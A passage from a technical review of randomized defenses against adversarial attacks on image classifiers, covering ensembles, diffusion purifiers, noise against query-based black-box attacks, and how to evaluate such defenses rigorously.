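Dbouk and Shanbhag also trained pools with these results in mind. They trained each new network on adversarial examples made against the whole pool, so that it stays fairly robust on its own. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under their ARC attack at 8/255 and the number of arithmetic operations per answer. The averaged networks were trained with a different method, designed for deterministic ensembles.

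| Architecture | One network | One of four at random | Four networks averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 42.0% (81 million) | 46.4% (81 million) | 46.3% (324 million) |
| MobileNetV1 | 46.2% (312 million) | 49.4% (312 million) | 49.4% (1.2 billion) |
| ResNet-18 | 48.7% (1.1 billion) | 52.1% (1.1 billion) | 52.2% (4.4 billion) |

This is the best experimental evidence that a randomized classifier can have a real advantage. The gain over one network is three to four points, and it may shrink under an attack that is better than ARC at fooling several networks at once. Averaging gives the same robustness, so the advantage of randomness here is that it takes less computation.

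### A deterministic classifier that does as well

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that, with two labels and a free attacker, for any randomized classifier some deterministic one does at least as well. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that the randomized classifier outputs $+1$. For each threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, let $h_t$ be the deterministic classifier that outputs $+1$ when $h(x)>t$.

If an input has the label $-1$, the attacker moves it to where $h$ is highest. If the value there is $s$, the randomized classifier is wrong with probability $s$. The same move makes $h_t$ wrong for every threshold below $s$, which is a fraction $s$ of all thresholds. The argument for the label $+1$ is the same with the lowest value of $h$. The randomized classifier's error therefore equals the average error of the threshold classifiers, at least for random pools and for noise with a probability density.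 When the two are equal, some threshold classifier must do at least as well as the randomized one.

In the example with A and B, $h$ is one half on both sides and zero in the middle. With a threshold below one half, the classifier answers $+1$ whenever A or B would, and its error is 100 percent. With a threshold of one half or more, it always answers $-1$, and its error is 50 percent. The average is 75 percent, which is the mixture's error.

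For a random pool, the matching classifier is a weighted vote. For input noise, it is randomized smoothing with a threshold that need not be one half. The best threshold depends on the data, so a plain majority vote can be worse than a single random draw. In the example, a vote that breaks ties in favour of $+1$ has an error of 100 percent.

The vote has to run every network, and it usually lies outside the defender's original family of classifiers. For instance, a vote over linear classifiers is generally not linear. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe a data distribution on which every linear classifier has an error of at least one third, but a mixture of two has an error of one quarter. Randomness gives no advantage if the family already contains every classifier whose $+1$ region is the union or intersection of two members' $+1$ regions. The set of all classifiers has this property,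 but neural networks of a fixed size generally do not.

### Three or more labels

The threshold argument fails with more than two labels. Suppose three equally common images, labeled cat, dog and fox, lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with side $1.8\epsilon$. The attacker can move any two of the images to a common point, but no point is within reach of all three. A deterministic classifier has to give each common point one label, so it can protect at most one of the images and its error is at least two thirds. A randomized classifier can pick either of the two possible labels with equal probability at every point that two images can reach, which gives an error of one half.

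In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) use graph theory to study such cases for discrete data distributions. They conclude that randomization can be crucial when there are many labels.

This advantage needs images with different labels that are less than $2\epsilon$ apart, so that one image could be a perturbed version of either. Such pairs are probably rare among photographs at a budget of 8/255. If images with different labels are always more than $2\epsilon$ apart, a deterministic classifier with no errors under attack exists, and randomness can only help defenders who can't find that classifier or lack the resources to use it.

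### Why the theorems do not conflict

| Result | What the randomized classifier competes with | Labels | Attacker's cost | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinot and colleagues, 2020 | The classifier it starts from | Two | Above zero | Some mixture is strictly better |
| Meunier and colleagues, 2021 | The best classifier in a given family | Any number | Zero | The best mixture is at least as good |
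| Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023 | Each member of the pool | Any number | Zero | A pair is better when $p$ is large enough |
| Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, 2023 | Every threshold on its own probabilities | Two | Zero | Some threshold is at least as good |

The penalty for attacking explains the difference between the results from 2020 and the last row, which look the most contradictory because both allow very broad classes of classifiers. Against a mixture, the attacker incurs the full penalty for moving an input but gets only a partial chance of an error. Suppose a move raises the chance of an error from 0 to one half and carries a penalty of 0.4. The attacker's net gain against the mixture is 0.1. Against the threshold classifiers, the attacker moves the input only for the half of the thresholds where the move succeeds, for a net gain of 0.6 each time and 0.3 on average. Thresholding therefore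 helps an attacker who faces a penalty, and the proof works only when the penalty is zero.

With two labels and no penalty on perturbations, whether randomness helps depends on the size allowed for the deterministic classifier. A mixture of networks can be more robust than every single network of a given size, but a larger deterministic classifier built from the same networks can match the mixture.

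### Fixing the draws in advance

A defender can also remove the randomness by drawing $t$ random values once, reusing them for every input, and taking a majority vote over the resulting predictions. Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, prove a guarantee for this method that holds even when the attacker knows the fixed values.

Suppose that the attacker cannot push the randomized classifier's chance of an error on some image above $1/2-\gamma$. For any one perturbed version of the image, a vote over many draws is then almost certainly right. The chance of a wrong vote falls exponentially with $t$, so a large enough $t$ makes it tiny for all perturbed versions together. Their theorem uses

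$$t=\frac{100}{\gamma^2}\log\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\delta},$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of perturbed versions and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. The fixed vote's error under attack is then at most $\delta$ plus the share of images on which the attacker can push the chance of an error to $1/2-\gamma$ or higher.

The vote performs nearly as well as the randomized classifier if, on most images, the attacker's chance of causing an error is close to 0 or close to 1. In the worst case it can perform much worse. If the attacker can raise the chance of an error to 40 percent on every image, the randomized classifier's error is 40 percent, but with $\gamma=0.1$ the bound allows the vote to be wrong on every image.

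The required number of draws is also very large. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 levels for each. With $\gamma=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives about 87 million draws. A standard concentration inequality reduces this to about 435,000, which is still far too many to run.

In practice, a few fixed draws may be enough to match the robustness of fresh randomness. Ahmadi and colleagues tested this on a defense that replaces three quarters of a network's first-layer filters with random ones. They trained 11 networks, each with its own fixed random filters, and took a vote. Accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 was 63.0 percent, compared with 62.5 percent for a vote over 30 fresh draws. But accuracy was higher under AutoAttack (67.0 percent) than under 20 steps of PGD, although AutoAttack is normally stronger. Probably neither attack was close to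 the worst case, so the test is weak evidence that the two versions are equally robust.

### Experiments with fixed seeds

Lucas and colleagues made three randomized defenses deterministic by resetting the random seed before every prediction, and attacked both versions with PGD on CIFAR-10.

Randomized smoothing was equally accurate under attack with fixed or random noise once it used about 5 noisy copies per prediction, far fewer than the usual 100. The fixed version loses its certificate because an attacker could tune a perturbation to the known noise, but PGD was no more effective against it. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes from combining several predictions near the image, not from the noise being unpredictable.

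The next defense adds noise to the image and then adjusts the result to be more likely under an energy-based model, which is a classifier that also scores how natural an image looks. The fixed and random versions performed nearly identically at four perturbation sizes, whether the defense used one, two or five noisy copies.

DiffPure, the diffusion purifier from the previous section, was the exception, since fixing its noise lowered accuracy from 88 to 67 percent. Alternating between two fixed patterns gave 83 percent, and using three matched the original accuracy. Lucas and colleagues infer that most of the protection comes from the deterministic denoising.

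The bound of Dbouk and Shanbhag gives a reason to doubt these figures. If each fixed pattern has an error of at least 33 percent, a defense that uses two patterns equally often cannot exceed 83.5 percent accuracy, and one that uses three cannot exceed 89 percent. The measured values are almost at these limits, which a defense can reach only if no perturbation fools two patterns. That is hard to believe, because other researchers' attacks fool DiffPure on about half of the images. PGD probably failed to find perturbations that fool several patterns.

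Lucas and colleagues also treat the noise added at the start as DiffPure's only source of randomness, although its denoising steps add noise too. If their seed fixed only the initial noise, some of the 67 percent still depended on randomness.

### What protects a diffusion purifier?

The two studies from the previous section that gave the attacker a purifier's random values explain their results differently. Liu and colleagues attribute the robustness mainly to randomness. Liu and Wei count as genuine only the accuracy that remains when the attacker knows the noise, and attribute the rest of the measured accuracy to gradient masking that EOT cannot remove.

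The evidence for the genuine part is strong, because Liu and Wei can roughly predict its size. With the noise fixed, they measured how much the purifier shrinks a small random change to the image. They then looked up how often the plain classifier survives an attack shrunk by the same factor. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 for three versions of the purifier.

| Where the purifier adds noise | Share of the change that remains | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy, noise known |
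|---|---|---|---|
| Before and during denoising | 23% | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| During denoising only | 20% | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| Before denoising only | 28% | 10.6% | 10.9% |

The remainder is harder to interpret. With unknown noise, the first version kept 59.3 percent under EOT, 35.6 points more than with known noise. By the formula of Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, part of this difference can be a real matching penny gap, where no single perturbation works for most noise patterns. The rest comes from EOT failing to find the best single perturbation. Only this second part is gradient masking, but Liu and Wei count the whole remainder as masking.

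They support their reading by comparing EOT's perturbations with the best ones for the noise the defense used. The cosine similarity was only 0.17, compared with 0.08 for a perturbation made for a different noise pattern. But even a perfect attacker who doesn't know the noise would score low. If the gradients for $n$ noise patterns were perpendicular and equally long, their average would have a similarity of only $1/\sqrt n$ with each. Both explanations therefore predict low similarity.

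Liu and colleagues' own figures suggest that weak attacks account for a good part of the remainder. Using 10 gradient samples per step instead of 1 lowered the accuracy of four purifiers by 12 to 13 points, with DiffPure falling from 69.0 to 56.0 percent. Later evaluations put DiffPure at about 46 percent. In two experiments with known noise, purifiers that add noise both before and during denoising, as DiffPure does, kept about 17 and 24 percent accuracy. Randomness could then explain at most 20 to 30 points of DiffPure's accuracy, and less if better attacks exist.

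*ADBM* (2024) offers some support for the randomness explanation. Using fewer denoising steps reduced robustness in a purifier that adds noise at each step, but had little effect in one that adds none. The paper attributes this difference to the missing randomness. The comparison is confounded, because using fewer steps also greatly reduced the first purifier's accuracy on unattacked images.

Even a real gap would not prove that the noise has to stay secret. A vote over many purifications might keep the same protection, as it did for randomized smoothing in the fixed-seed experiments. To test this directly, one could fix 20 noise patterns, give them to the attacker, and have the attacker target the averaged prediction. If accuracy stayed near 46 percent, the protection would come from averaging and would require 20 purifications per image. If it fell towards 20 percent, DiffPure would be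 a case where unpredictability itself helps.

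## Does randomness protect a model that attackers can only query?

Nearly every attack described so far computes gradients from the model's weights. But many models run behind an online service that returns only answers, so the attacker has to infer from those answers which way to change the image. Noise is more useful to the defender here because the answers are the attacker's only information.

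### Attacking with scores or labels

When a service returns a score for every label, attackers usually try to lower the margin $M(x)$, the correct label's score minus the highest other score. The margin is positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong.

One kind of attack estimates the gradient of the margin. The attacker picks a random direction $u$, takes a small step of size $\mu$ along it, and computes

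$$\frac{M(x+\mu u)-M(x)}{\mu}\,u.$$

The average over many random directions approximates the gradient, and the attacker then proceeds as in PGD.

Random search attacks don't use the gradient. The Square attack changes a randomly placed square of the image and keeps the change only if the margin falls. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) reports that this attack fooled an undefended ImageNet network on every image at a maximum-norm budget of 0.05, using 74 queries on average.

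If the service returns only the predicted label, the attacker can start from a heavily altered image that the model misclassifies. A binary search between that image and the original finds a point on the decision boundary. The attacker then follows the boundary towards the original until the change is within the allowed size. This typically takes thousands of queries.

### How little noise it takes

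Score-based attacks depend on small differences in the model's scores. Suppose a change to the image lowers the margin by 0.001, and the defender adds noise that gives each reading of the margin a standard deviation of 0.01. The difference between two readings then has a standard deviation of 0.014, so the attacker sees the right sign only 53 percent of the time. Ordinary users hardly notice the noise, because an image with a margin of 0.2 would change label only if the noise exceeded 20 standard deviations.

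An attacker can read each image $k$ times and average. If the noise has standard deviation $s$ and the true difference is $\Delta$, the sign is right with probability $\Phi(z)$ when

$$k=2z^2\left(\frac{s}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

| Noise as a multiple of the difference | Right sign, one reading of each image | Readings of each image for 84% | Readings of each image for 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 2 | 8 |
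| 10 | 53% | 200 | 800 |
| 100 | 50.3% | 20,000 | 80,000 |

An attacker who can only query the model needs a hundred times more queries to average out noise that is ten times larger. A white-box attacker doesn't have this problem. In *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization*, Khan, Khan and colleagues (2019) found that a white-box attack could overcome noise on the output by averaging a small number of samples. The same noise greatly reduced the success of an attack that estimates the gradient from pairs of queries, even when the attacker averaged over the noise and ran twice as many steps.

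The attacker can also take larger steps, since doubling $\Delta$ cuts the required readings to a quarter. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021), Qin, Fan and colleagues analysed this for noise added to the input and found that the defense's effectiveness depends on the ratio between the noise and the attacker's step. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) had reported that small input noise neutralizes most of the eight query attacks it tested. Qin and colleagues replied that earlier work overestimated how well small noise works because attackers can adapt their step size. When the noise and the attacker's step were both 0.01, NES, a common gradient-estimation attack, almost never failed on CIFAR-10. But very large steps weaken the attack, because the estimate no longer describes the loss near the image. On ImageNet, raising the step from 0.01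 to 0.05 raised NES's failure rate from 5.1 to 22.8 percent.

### Noise on the input, in the features and on the scores

A defender can add noise to the image, the activations inside the network, or the logits. Noise on the image or the activations passes through the network, so its effect on the scores varies from image to image. Noise on the logits has a known size, but it can still change the label when the top two scores are close.

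Qin and colleagues argue that averaging has a limited effect on input noise, because one term in their bound on the attacker's error remains however many readings the attacker takes. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) point out in *Dashed Line Defense* that the argument fails because this is an upper bound, and a defender would need a lower bound to show that the attacker must do badly.

Qin and colleagues' own experiments show that averaging several readings per step can help an attacker a great deal. With 10,000 queries per image on CIFAR-10, the Square attack failed on 30 percent of images with one reading per step, 16 percent with five and 12 percent with ten. The NES attack on ImageNet did slightly worse with averaging, which used queries that it needed for more steps.

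The evidence for input noise is strongest when it is combined with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, adding noise to an adversarially trained network raised the Square attack's failure rate from 50 to 73 percent, while clean accuracy fell from 89.5 to 87.4 percent. Qin and colleagues tried averaging at most ten readings per step in that comparison, so averaging more might remove some of the gain.

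### Random Logit Scaling

Dashtbani and colleagues published a different kind of output noise in July 2026. Random Logit Scaling multiplies all the logits by one random positive number $c$, drawn afresh for each query. The order of the labels stays the same, so the defense never changes an answer and clean accuracy is unaffected. The scores change a lot, because the ratio between any two label probabilities becomes

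$$\frac{p_i'}{p_j'}=\left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^{c}.$$

If two labels have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the margin is 0.2. It falls to 0.10 when $c=0.5$ and rises to 0.97 when $c=10$.

The table gives the Square attack's success rate on a CIFAR-10 network by the number of readings the attacker averaged at each step. The budget is again 0.05.

| Defense | Clean accuracy lost (points) | 1 reading | 10 readings | 25 readings | 100 readings |
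|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, 0.01 | 0.8 | 57% | 83% | 97% | 84% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 3.4 | 57% | 74% | 95% | 85% |
| Feature noise | 0.6 | 59% | 72% | 85% | 84% |
| Logit noise | 0.4 | 57% | 70% | 87% | 84% |
| Scaling, $c$ from 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 40% | 55% | 62% | 74% |
| Scaling, $c$ from 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 36% | 43% | 76% | 73% |

The results for 1 and 10 readings come from 2,000 images and 1,000 attack steps, and the others from 1,000 images, so small differences across a row mean little. With a limit of 10,000 queries per image, taking 100 readings per step leaves only 100 steps, which probably explains why the attack on the noise defenses did worse with 100 readings than with 25.

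Scaling was the strongest of these defenses at every level of averaging, but the attack's success against it roughly doubled as the number of readings per step rose from 1 to 100. Against the widest range of $c$, with a limit of 10,000 queries, the attack fooled the network on 46 percent of images with one reading per step and 73 percent with 100. These results contradict the suggestion by Dashtbani and colleagues that the defense is genuinely robust because, with one reading per step, raising the limit from 5,000 to 10,000 queries added only about two percentage points to the attack's success.

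A more likely reason for the plateau is that the search gets stuck. A small $c$ makes the margin look small. If the attack stores that margin as its best so far, almost no later candidate will improve on it. This would also explain why successful attacks on the widest range took only 92 queries on average.

The attacker may not need to average. In Dashtbani and colleagues' threat model, the service returns the logits scaled by $c$. If the true logits are 4, 3 and 0, the gap between the top two divided by the gap between the highest and lowest is 1/4 for every $c$. This ratio reaches zero at the decision boundary, so an attacker could minimize it with one reading per step. The published tests did not include this attack.

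### From random to deterministic false scores

Random scores can reveal more to an attacker than consistent false ones. Fu and colleagues' Dashed Line Defense replaces the true margin with one of two false values. When the true margin falls, the higher value falls and the lower one rises, so an attacker who sees only one value does not know whether to raise or lower it. They tested a version that picks between the two values at random and a version that picks by a fixed rule, and the two did about equally well against four variants of the Square attack.

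But the random version has a weakness that those attacks did not use. An attacker can resubmit one image until two different values appear, and the larger one must be the value that falls with the true margin. If both values are equally likely, this takes three queries on average, though Fu and colleagues give five. Because of this weakness, Fu and colleagues recommend the fixed rule.

One of the inventors of Random Logit Scaling has since worked on a deterministic defense. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, write that attackers can undo random defenses by averaging or by using more queries. Their defense returns false scores whose gradient points away from the true one. With 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, the Square attack succeeded on 31 percent of images against this defense, compared with 47 percent against scaling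 and 99 percent with no defense. On ImageNet, averaging ten readings gave a success rate of 24 percent against the new defense and 36 percent against scaling. An attack that reverses direction whenever it stalls raised the success rate against the new defense from 24 to 30 percent.

### Attackers who ignore the scores

Defenses that alter the scores but keep the label give no protection against label-only attacks, as Dashtbani and colleagues and Fu and colleagues both acknowledge. These defenses leave the decision boundary unchanged, so every adversarial example for the original model still works.

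Noise on the input disrupts the binary search by changing labels near the boundary, but the affected zone can be narrow. If the boundary is roughly flat near the image, noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 per colour value moves the image towards or away from it by about 0.02 in Euclidean distance, compared with a Euclidean budget of 1 in Qin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests. An attacker who goes one standard deviation past the boundary gets the right label 84 percent of the time from a single query, and more than 99 percent of the time from a vote of nine. Locating the boundary much more precisely takes far more queries, but the attacker rarely needs to.

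The attacker can also submit a set of images to the defense, train a substitute network on the returned labels, and attack that network with ordinary gradients. Randomness in the defense makes some of the training labels wrong, but the attacker's gradients are free of noise.

*Beware the Black-Box* used substitute models to test nine defenses on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. It left out attacks that rely on queries alone, partly because earlier work had found that small input noise might stop them. Seven of the nine defenses improved security by less than 25 percent compared with an undefended network. Four of the nine, including BaRT, transform the input at random, so at least two of these were among the seven.

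### Submitting the same image again

Randomness also lets an attacker resubmit the same image until the model misclassifies it, whereas a deterministic model would give the same answer every time. The attacker needs no gradients or scores. Lucas and colleagues call the resulting loss of robustness the "Nag Factor", after research on children who keep asking until their parents give in.

If the defense labels an image correctly with probability $p$ on each independent draw, it is right $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$.

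| Chance of a right answer on one try | Still right after 10 tries | After 100 tries | After 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 95% | 59.9% | 0.6% | about 0% |

A defense that is right 99 percent of the time has only a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 tries. If the attacker perturbs the image first, even a weak perturbation that raises the chance of an error to only 5 percent will succeed within 100 tries more than 99 percent of the time.

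Lucas and colleagues compare the random defense with a version that uses the same random seed for every query. They state that the random version's chance of labeling an input correctly on all $N$ queries, $p^N$, can never exceed the fixed version's accuracy on that input, but this is true only on average. Suppose the random defense labels each of 1,000 images correctly 99 percent of the time. A fixed seed gets about 990 of them right on every try. The random defense also gets about 990 right on the first try, but it gets only about 366 right on all 100 tries. The random defense is better on the ten or so images that the fixed seed gets wrong, since it has a 37 percent chance of labeling each one correctly 100 times in a row and the fixed version has none.

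Lucas and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the answers into votes, as randomized smoothing does. The random version was less robust to repeated submission than the fixed-seed version at every vote size they tried, including the usual 100 copies.

When each answer is a vote over many random draws, resubmitting an image until the model gets it wrong works only for images near the decision boundary. If there are two labels and 60 percent of single draws are right, a vote of 100 draws is still wrong about 2 percent of the time, so the image has an 11 percent chance of being classified correctly in all of 100 submissions. If 80 percent of draws are right, the vote is almost never wrong and the attacker gains almost nothing by resubmitting. A defense that uses one draw per answer lacks this protection. Random Logit Scaling is immune to resubmission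 because it never changes the label.

### Caching, rate limits and seeds

A service could store its answers and return the same one whenever it receives the same image. An attacker then gains nothing by repeating an identical query, but can get a new answer by changing one colour value by one step. Matching near-duplicates is harder to evade, but Qin and colleagues note that an attacker can spread the queries over a long period, which forces the defender to store and search a long history.

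Rate limits reduce $N$. If the defense classifies an image correctly 99 percent of the time, an attacker with ten tries has only about a one in ten chance of getting a misclassification. A limit also makes it harder to average away noise, which is the strongest practical argument for noise on a service that restricts queries. Attackers can weaken both effects by using many accounts or working together.

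The defender could also derive the seed from the image, using a secret key. The same image then always gets the same answer, so an attacker can't learn more by repeating a query and averaging the answers, and the defender doesn't have to store past queries. But a one-step change to the image still produces a new random draw.

A single fixed seed for all images removes this loophole, because near-identical images get the same noise and usually the same label. But it also makes scores consistent across queries, so an attacker who estimates gradients or uses random search can rely on small score differences again. Lucas and colleagues found fixed seeds about as robust as fresh randomness in most of their white-box tests, but left query-only attacks on the fixed versions to future work.

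When the noise can change the label, no rule for choosing seeds can both hide small score differences and deny the attacker extra tries. To hide the differences, the defense has to give neighbouring images independent noise, and the attacker can then use those images as extra tries.

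## How should the robustness of a randomized defense be tested?

Any attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so testing a randomized defense means looking for the strongest attack one can build against it. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to argue that no attack works, because an attacker needs only one that does. A few avoidable mistakes produced most of the inflated figures in earlier sections, and a careful test rules out each of them.

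### Settling the rules first

Before testing, the evaluator should specify the perturbation norm and budget, what the attacker knows, how many times the attacker may submit an image, and how the defense turns random draws into an answer. The evaluator should score a defense that answers from one draw by its average probability of a correct answer, and one that votes over 20 draws by the accuracy of its 20-draw votes. An evaluator who chooses the number of draws after seeing the results can pick the one that makes the defense look best.

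The attack should target the same prediction rule that the defense uses. If the defense averages softmax probabilities, the attack should compute its loss on that average. If the defense uses a small pool of models, the attack should target them individually and in groups, as well as through their mean gradient.

Some models are random by accident. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) point out in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* that a PyTorch model left in training mode keeps its dropout on. Running the same image through the model twice and comparing the scores catches this.

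### Finding a usable gradient

Evaluations should try exact gradients first wherever they exist, because poor substitutes made BaRT look more than twice as robust as it was. But Athalye and colleagues note that BPDA also works on networks that are already differentiable, when a substitute gives a more useful gradient than the true one, so it is worth running both attacks and keeping the lower accuracy.

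The next job is to find out how noisy the gradient is. The evaluator can average $m$ gradient samples, repeat this with $m$ new draws, and count the share $a$ of entries whose signs agree. If each averaged sign is right with probability $q$, then $a=q^2+(1-q)^2$, which rearranges to

$$2q-1=\sqrt{2a-1}.$$

The left side is the share of the ideal gain that a signed step achieves, under the same linear approximation as before. If 52 percent of signs agree, a step gets about 20 percent of the ideal gain, and if 68 percent agree, about 60 percent. In a real network $q$ differs between entries, so the formula overestimates the average of $2q-1$. Low agreement is therefore a clear sign that the attack needs more samples or smaller steps. High agreement shows only that the estimate is stable, and it may still be the gradient of the wrong loss.

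### Raising one setting at a time

More steps help an attack that has not converged, more samples help one with noisy gradients, and more restarts help one that gets stuck in local maxima. An evaluator who raises all three together learns that the attack was too weak but not why. The step size needs retuning each time because its best value depends on the number of samples.

An evaluator should keep strengthening the attack until accuracy stops falling, as is usually advised, and should also try other losses and optimizers, because a flat curve shows only that this particular attack has stopped improving. On the tuned Imagenette version of BaRT, going from 5 to 20 samples left accuracy at about 75 percent, but a different loss and optimizer later brought it down to 6 percent.

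### Checking on fresh draws

An attack that stops as soon as the model misclassifies the image often leaves it just past the decision boundary, where a little randomness restores the correct label. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021) measured this on CIFAR-10 in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* by adding random noise of up to 8/255 to finished adversarial examples. The table gives accuracy before and after the noise.

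| Attack | Undefended network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.0% → 0.0% | 69.2% → 69.3% |
| DeepFool | 0.8% → 74.6% | 71.2% → 75.7% |
| FAB | 0.0% → 84.4% | 66.7% → 78.8% |
| Square | 0.4% → 56.4% | 71.8% → 77.6% |

DeepFool and FAB look for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, and the Square attack tends to stop at its first success. PGD uses the whole budget, and its adversarial examples still work after the noise is added. Neither network in the table is a randomized defense, but the undefended one would look robust if someone added this noise and tested it only with FAB.

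Selecting the best result from several restarts causes the opposite error, overstating the attack's success. Suppose that ten restarts each end at a perturbation that fools the defense on 30 percent of draws, and the evaluator tests each perturbation ten times and keeps the best. On average, the selected perturbation will seem to fool the defense 53 percent of the time. The evaluator should therefore save the chosen images and classify them again with new random draws.

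Evaluations of diffusion purifiers give a further reason to use majority voting. Purified copies of one image can differ a good deal, so one wrong answer is weak evidence of which side of the expected boundary the image is on. A majority vote is better evidence, and in clear cases the 50 runs used in the MEFA tests were enough. However, a vote over 50 purifications measures a defense that takes 50 times the computation of a single purification. If the deployed version will purify each image once, the one-draw figure is the relevant one, and a good report gives both.

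Each reported figure also needs a confidence interval. With 1,000 test images and accuracy near 50 percent, the 95 percent interval is about plus or minus 3 percentage points. Extra random draws per image narrow the interval only if the classifier is right on some draws and wrong on others for the same image. If the classifier is always right on half the images and always wrong on the other half, only more images would narrow it.

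### A version with the randomness fixed

Lucas and colleagues recommend testing a randomized defense alongside a deterministic version, for instance one that resets the random seed before every prediction. The evaluator can then use exact gradients and ordinary attacks. If the deterministic version survives strong attacks, the defense doesn't depend on secrecy, and the simpler deterministic version is probably the better one to use.

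If an attack succeeds when the defense's random seed is fixed, the randomized defense may still be robust, since the attacker may have tuned the perturbation to that seed. Testing the same adversarial images on new seeds helps to check this. If they still fool the model, the randomized defense is weak too; otherwise, its robustness remains uncertain.

Lucas and colleagues also suggest running a query-only attack on both the randomized defense and a version with its randomness fixed. If the attack does much better on the fixed version, randomness may have been hiding a weakness. This is only a hint, because noise hampers query-only attacks whether or not the underlying model is robust.

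### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five symptoms of obfuscated gradients:

1. Single-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
2. Attacks without access to the model's gradients do better than white-box attacks.
3. Attacks with no limit on the perturbation fail to reach 100 percent success.
4. Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
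5. A larger budget does not increase the success rate.

The fourth needs care with a randomized defense. A model that is right on 99.9 percent of random draws will give about 100 wrong answers in 100,000 tries even on the clean image. An attack on a point should count as successful only if a vote over new draws is also wrong.

Athalye and colleagues warned that the list of five signs might not cover every case, and it missed parametric noise injection. The inventors of that defense had reported none of the signs. When Popovic and colleagues tested learned noise in the weights, the ten-step attack was also stronger than the single-step attack, as it should be. At a budget of 4/255, a ResNet-50 kept 71.2 percent accuracy under the single-step attack and 60.6 percent under the ten-step attack. Yet averaging the gradients removed the defense's whole advantage, as described earlier.

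The likely reason is that the signs are based on comparisons between attacks. These comparisons detect gradients that fail outright, but noise that leaves each gradient partly right weakens all gradient attacks and may not change their ranking. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an EOT attack to the checklist, but caution that even this may miss some cases.

### AutoAttack's random mode

AutoAttack became the standard automatic test because it needs no hand-tuning. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020) introduced it and tested it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, including some randomized ones. The standard version combines two forms of AutoPGD with FAB and Square. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, the random mode keeps only AutoPGD, with two losses, and by default averages 20 gradient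 samples per step.

AutoPGD starts with a step of twice the budget. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than 75 percent of recent steps raised the loss, and resumes from the best point so far. Both rules compare loss values, which are noisy under a randomized defense. A useful step can therefore appear not to raise the loss, and the attack can resume from a point whose loss was high only by chance. More samples reduce the problem, but it may partly explain why the random mode left the tuned BaRT at 88.6 percent on Imagenette.

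The random mode also has no gradient-free attack to reveal broken gradients, and Boytsov and colleagues showed how much that can matter. They put a small convolutional network with a skip connection in front of a frozen classifier and trained the network on adversarial examples for one epoch or less at a tiny learning rate. Every part was differentiable, yet PGD with 50 steps and five restarts lowered accuracy by only a few points, while a variant of BPDA succeeded almost every time. Square and an attack that estimates gradients from queries partly worked on single models, but both failed when the defense picked one of three such models at random.

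On CIFAR-10, with classifiers that had already been adversarially trained, the random trio scored 90.8 percent under AutoAttack but 18.2 percent under an attack designed for the trio. AutoAttack does detect randomness, but Boytsov and colleagues describe its response as an easy-to-miss warning that suggests the random mode, which would have included only gradient attacks.

RobustBench, the public leaderboard that ranks defenses using AutoAttack, avoids the problem by excluding randomized defenses. It accepts only models with a fully deterministic forward pass, generally nonzero gradients and no optimization inside the model. The inventors of randomized defenses therefore choose their own comparisons.

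### Smoothing the loss surface

EOT averages over the defense's draws at one point. If the loss surface is also jagged, the average gradient at that point may still be a poor guide to the surface around it. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, therefore average over nearby points too:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla_x L\left(f(x+\eta_i;\theta_{ij}),y\right),\qquad \eta_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

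This is the same Gaussian blur that randomized smoothing uses, but the attacker applies it to the loss and leaves the classifier unchanged. With $\sigma=0$ the formula reduces to EOT. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for six defenses on a ResNet-18 under 100-step PGD.

| Defense | Randomized? | PGD | PGD with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric noise injection | Yes | 31.4% | 13.7% |
| Learn2Perturb | Yes | 20.5% | 18.2% |
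| SE-SNN | Yes | 13.9% | 12.5% |
| Weight-covariance alignment | Yes | 58.6% | 37.6% |
| k-winners-take-all | No | 48.2% | 30.7% |
| Anti-adversaries | No | 43.6% | 25.9% |

For a randomized defense, visiting $m$ nearby points also means taking $m$ more random draws, so some of the gain may come from ordinary averaging over those draws. That can't explain the results for the two deterministic defenses, whose measured robustness fell by more than 17 points with smoothing. Stronger attacks could lower these figures further. In tests by Gao and colleagues, an attack on k-winners-take-all that averaged 1,000 noisy copies per step succeeded 100 percent of the time.

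Eustratiadis and colleagues recommend combining smoothing with EOT. Smoothing adds a setting to tune, because too much of it produces a loss surface that differs from the real classifier's.

### Searching a small subspace

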